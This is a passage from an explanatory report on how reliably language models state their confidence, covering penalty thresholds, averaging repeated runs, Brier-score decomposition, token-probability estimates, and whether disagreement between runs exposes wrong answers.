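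Changing the penalty for wrong answers could help show whether a model's stated confidence measures its belief or its readiness to commit to an answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining scores 0. A model with credence c should answer when c is greater than L/(1 + L). With a credence of 0.8, it should answer if a wrong answer loses 2 points, since the threshold is 0.67, and abstain if a wrong answer loses 10, since the threshold is 0.91. It should state 80% in both cases, because the penalty doesn't affect whether the answer is right. If the number measured readiness to commit, it would fall as the penalty rose.

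The abstention experiments don't include this test because they collected verbalised confidence before mentioning any threshold or option to abstain. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that GPT-4o's probabilities for the answer options shifted when the prompt contained a threshold. If verbalised confidence behaves the same way, a larger model could give a very steady number under one set of instructions and a different, equally steady number under another, with no change in what it knows about the answer.

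## Does averaging runs help, and does their spread reveal errors?

A user who gets a different confidence on every run can ask several times and take the mean. If the runs are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of K runs has a standard deviation of σ/√K. Averaging four runs reduces a standard deviation of 14 points to 7, and averaging 16 reduces it to 3.5.

Averaging runs doesn't correct stated confidence that is too high on average. Suppose a model's stated confidence averages 79% over a set of questions, but only 60% of its answers are right. More runs give a more precise estimate of the 79%, but the 19-point gap remains.

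### What averaging removes

The Brier score makes this precise. If a fixed answer has a probability η of being right, and the stated confidence has a mean of m and a variance of σ², the expected Brier score of a K-run mean is

η(1 − η) + (m − η)² + σ²/K.

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer itself, and the second comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. Averaging more runs shrinks only the third. With η = 0.60, m = 0.79 and σ = 0.14, the expected score is 0.296 for one run, 0.281 for the mean of four, and 0.276 for the mean of an unlimited number. A model that stated 60% every time would score 0.240.

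*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, gives a general version of this argument: the Brier score of an average forecast is better than the average Brier score of the separate forecasts. In its tests, minor variations on simple averaging gave no meaningful further improvement.

The gain from averaging gives an indirect estimate of the within-question standard deviation. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), forecasts from GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity had a Brier score of 0.152, and the mean of ten independent forecasts scored 0.142. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the within-question variance, so this gain implies a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points, part of which probably came from differences in the search results. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports five forecasts on each of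 965 questions. For one model, the individual forecasts scored 0.1648 on average and the median of five scored 0.1610. If the median behaves roughly like the mean, the standard deviation was about 7 points.

In the GPT-5.1 experiment, averaging ten runs also reduced some contradictions much more than others. If a contradiction came entirely from random variation, averaging would cut its squared size by 90%. For an event and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 1, the squared error fell by 76%, so most of it was random. For sets of several outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the squared error fell by only 21%, so most of it was systematic and more runs would not have removed it.

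Models that grade other models' answers have the same problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a preference for whichever answer comes first can skew the majority verdict even over repeated trials. Averaging may also discard useful variation. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) argues that averaging treats all variation as noise, even though human experts may read the same item differently and a model standing in for them should predict that disagreement.

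### Which runs to average

When the answer can change from run to run, the mean over all runs may not describe confidence in any one answer. In the earlier worked example, the model's confidence averaged 90 in the 60% of runs that gave answer A and 60 in the 40% that gave answer B, so the mean over all runs was 78. The mean of 90 refers to A, but it excludes the runs that gave B.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, averaged confidence only over the runs that gave the majority answer. If M is the set of those runs, their measure is

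c̄_M = (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} c_i.

They also calculated answer consistency and a combined score, the mean of the two. In the example, A's combined score would be (90 + 60)/2 = 75.

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, on 17 sets of questions. They sampled ten full responses per question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to estimate the results of using one, two, five or eight runs. They judged each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

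| Field | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Answer consistency, 8 runs | Combined score, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Averaging the stated confidence helped in every field, and outside mathematics most of the gain came within the first five runs. But two runs with the combined score did better than eight runs with either measure alone.

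A second run may help because it identifies questions on which errors are common. When two runs disagree, at most one answer can be right, and Del and colleagues pick between them at random, so the chosen answer has at most a 50% chance of being correct. With two runs, answer consistency is either 100% or 50%, so a disagreement lowers the combined score by 25 points.

The gain from averaging reflects more than reduced noise. The majority answer can change as runs accumulate, so some of the answers scored after eight runs differ from those scored after one. The mathematics figure also gives a third of its weight to just 60 competition problems, where the AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.817. On 1,101 law questions it rose only from 0.574 to 0.594, so something other than run-to-run variation evidently made stated confidence a poor guide there.

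### Reading the average from one response

A service that reveals token probabilities offers a cheaper route. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* replaces the number a model writes with the expected value over the digits it might have written:

Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. Like Soru and Marshall's weighted mean, this uses the distribution over confidence tokens instead of a single draw from it.

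The paper tested the method on Qwen3-32B with four classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It used both the AUROC and the AUARC, which is roughly the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | AUARC | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
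| One stated number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Mean of four stated numbers | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Expected value from one response | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

The expected value matched the four-run mean on AUARC with a quarter of the compute. Neither method changed the calibration error by more than 0.003, which fits the earlier argument that averaging does not change overconfidence.

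Part of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties rather than removing noise. The stated numbers took at most 12 distinct values on any task, while the expected values took at least 630. On the film reviews, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of the answers when using stated numbers but only 28.1% when using expected values, because the stated numbers had no threshold in between.

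The formula treats the two digits as independent, although a model chooses the units digit after it has written the tens digit. The service returns probabilities for the units digit that follows the tens digit the model wrote, but not for those that would have followed other tens digits. Suppose a model writes 95 with a probability of 60% and 80 with a probability of 40%, for a true mean of 89. The tens part of the formula is 86 either way. If the model writes "9", the units part is 5 and the estimate is 91, but if it writes "8", the units part is 0 and the estimate is 86. The estimate therefore still varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points compared with 7.3 for the stated number. The paper's justification for the approximation is that the tens digit contributes most of the value. Like Soru and Marshall's method, the calculation leaves out variation in the answer and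 the reasoning.

### Several estimates in one response

Asking for several estimates at once also saves calls. Jhang gives an example in which a model rates the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for one number, it gave 2%. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%.

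The model writes each of these five numbers with the earlier ones in its context, so they aren't independent runs. If each estimate has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the mean of K estimates has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five estimates reduces the standard deviation by only about 8%, compared with 55% for five independent runs.

In one of Jhang's preregistered experiments, four models solved problems with exact answers, some of which required updating a probability using Bayes' rule. The average error was 5.05 percentage points when the models gave a single number, 7.75 when they gave several estimates, and 10.51 when they also gave each estimate a weight. Averaging those weighted estimates with or without their weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so asking for weights seems to have made the estimates themselves worse.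 The error was only 0.76 points when the models were asked to work through the calculation.

Using several estimates reduced the average error on a second kind of problem, which gave the success or failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall chance of success. The average error fell from 7.89 points with one number to 2.13 with weighted estimates, but only because of one model, Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The average error of the other models rose by 2.8 points.

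### Do repeated answers expose errors?

If a model is guessing, its answers should differ between runs, so disagreement might reveal errors that are not apparent from a single confident response. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with 100 trivia questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence together. A second request showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was true. The model then answered the question afresh in three further runs, and the share of these that matched the original answer was recorded as that answer's support.

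Automatic scoring had marked several correct answers as wrong, so Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand. They also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. On the remaining 99 questions, DeepSeek got nine wrong and Claude got eight wrong. The table gives the AUROC of each measure, counting ties as half.

| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
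| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability stated on the second request | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Support from three further runs | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Mean of stated confidence and support | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Support was the weakest measure for both models. Adding it to the stated confidence raised the AUROC for one model and lowered it for the other, but neither change was statistically reliable.

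Repeated mistakes explain much of this. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further runs, and Claude repeated two of its eight. These included wrong answers about a boxer and about where ambulances originated. An error repeated in every run has full support, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. Even if every correct DeepSeek answer had full support, the AUROC could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × 0.5)/9, or 0.78, barely above the 0.765 that Meyer and colleagues found. The same limit for Claude is 0.875.

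These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.90 for DeepSeek's 0.765. The ranking of the measures also depends on the models. Answer consistency was the better measure in the open models that Müller and colleagues tested.

Three runs may be too few to expose some errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, three runs will all give that answer about half the time, but 20 runs will all give it only about 1% of the time. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that, for questions about medical images, the AUROC of answer consistency rose with the number of samples and that 10 to 20 samples were enough for stable estimates.

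More runs won't expose an error that a model makes nearly every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared separate replications of the same test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1's runs agreed on a wrong answer in every replication. Part of that agreement came from the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled the options, the majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions they tested for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini.

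Meyer and colleagues also changed the wording of the second request while keeping the answers fixed. One version asked for the probability of being correct on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from 1. The stated probabilities moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average, and four to nine of the 99 answers (4.0% to 9.1%) crossed a threshold of 0.8. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, so wording probably caused nearly all of its changes. Claude ran at its default settings, so without repeats of the original request we can't tell how many of its answers would have crossed the threshold anyway.

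### A forum study that points the other way

An engineer's exploratory study, posted on an online forum, found a much closer link between the stability of repeated answers and their accuracy. The engineer asked four models for the total hours of play in one season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered five times per league, in separate conversations with web search on and memory off, and the engineer ran the whole exercise twice. The study defined stability as 1 minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean, and accuracy as 1 minus the relative error.

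Stability accounted for 94% of the variance in average accuracy across the 64 sets of five answers. This rose to 99.5% after the author removed 12 sets in which the model had declined to answer a simpler question about the same league without web search. Across all 64 sets, average self-reported confidence accounted for only 2% of the variance. In one case, a model stated 90% confidence in a figure that was almost 30% wrong.

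Part of this link between accuracy and stability comes from how the two are defined. If four answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too low, average accuracy is 94% and stability is about 86%. If the fifth is 60% too low, they fall to 88% and about 70%. As long as most answers are right, a larger mistake must reduce both. The link fails when all five answers share a mistake, as in some of the excluded sets, where models guessed the same wrong number of games each time. Meyer and colleagues used trivia questions that allowed no partial credit, so a single bad run could not create the same pattern.

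### The spread of the confidences themselves

All of this evidence concerns the spread of answers, and none of these studies tested whether answers are wrong more often when stated confidence varies more across identical runs. Del and colleagues averaged the confidences without using their spread, and the forum study compared accuracy only with average confidence. Jhang compared the spread of several estimates with their error, but the estimates came from single responses. Jhang also planned this analysis after seeing the results and treats it as exploratory.

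Spread in the answers and spread in the confidence need separate evidence, because either can change between runs with little or no change in the other. In the invented *Fight Club* runs, for example, the confidence changes but the answer doesn't.

A test would also have to allow for the confidence ceiling of 100, which leaves less room for variation when average confidence is high. If a model is wrong more often when its average confidence is low, the questions with the widest spread will have more wrong answers even if the spread adds no information beyond the average. A researcher would need to compare questions with similar average confidence and check whether those with wider spread had more wrong answers.
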